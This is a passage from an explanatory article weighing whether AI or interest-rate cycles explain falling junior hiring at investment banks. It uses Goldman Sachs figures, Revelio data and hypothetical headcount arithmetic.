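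Even if the 5% is accurate, the change among analysts could be much larger or smaller. Suppose a bank has 20,000 junior staff, of whom 600 are investment banking analysts. If it cut two-thirds of the analysts and nobody else, its junior headcount would fall by only 2%. It could also lose 5% of its junior staff by closing branches, without cutting any analysts.

### Deals, interest rates and the hiring boom

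Almost all these comparisons start in 2022, which is a difficult baseline for studying bankers. Acquisitions had reached a record in 2021, and banks had hired heavily to keep up. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates from near zero in March 2022, and they were above 5% by the middle of 2023. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, while rates were still rising.

Higher rates make the loans behind a leveraged buyout more expensive, so a fund like Elm can't pay as much and more deals fall through. Banks then need fewer pitchbooks, whether or not they have AI. Their cheapest response is to hire fewer graduates, because they then pay no severance and keep the experienced bankers who know the clients. An ordinary slump can therefore explain the fall in junior jobs that Revelio found. It doesn't explain why middle and senior jobs grew, although banks may have promoted many of the people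 they hired during the boom.

The measured change in headcount also depends on the starting year. If a bank had 100 analysts in 2019, 130 at the peak in 2022 and 120 today, it has 8% fewer than when ChatGPT appeared but 20% more than before the boom. Comparing exposed occupations with others at the same firm doesn't isolate AI's effect, because investment banking analysts are both highly exposed to AI and unusually sensitive to interest rates. It would be better to compare banks that adopted AI early with similar banks that adopted it late, over the same years and with the same mix of deals.

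By 2026, weak markets could no longer explain low hiring at banks. Goldman's chief executive, David Solomon, described conditions as "top quartile" in October, yet the bank had fewer staff than a year earlier. Timothy Lee, who heads a student finance society at Warwick University, complained in 董's article that banks used to hire more when they did well and no longer need to. A strong market can hide the effect of AI on jobs, just as a slump can exaggerate it, so flat hiring in a strong year may be a warning sign for graduates.

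Goldman is still an uncertain example. Its finance chief, Denis Coleman, wants more business that can grow without many extra people, including lending to hedge funds and other trading clients. Revenue from equities financing rose 96% in a year, mostly because the firm committed more money and took more risk. Goldman could grow this way without hiring even if it had no AI.

ChatGPT for Financial Services can't have caused any of these figures, since OpenAI launched it less than three weeks before the end of Goldman's quarter. Its effect on analyst classes will also take time to appear, because American banks often choose their summer interns a year or more ahead and hire most of their analysts from among them. Many of the analysts starting in 2027 had already accepted their places before the launch.
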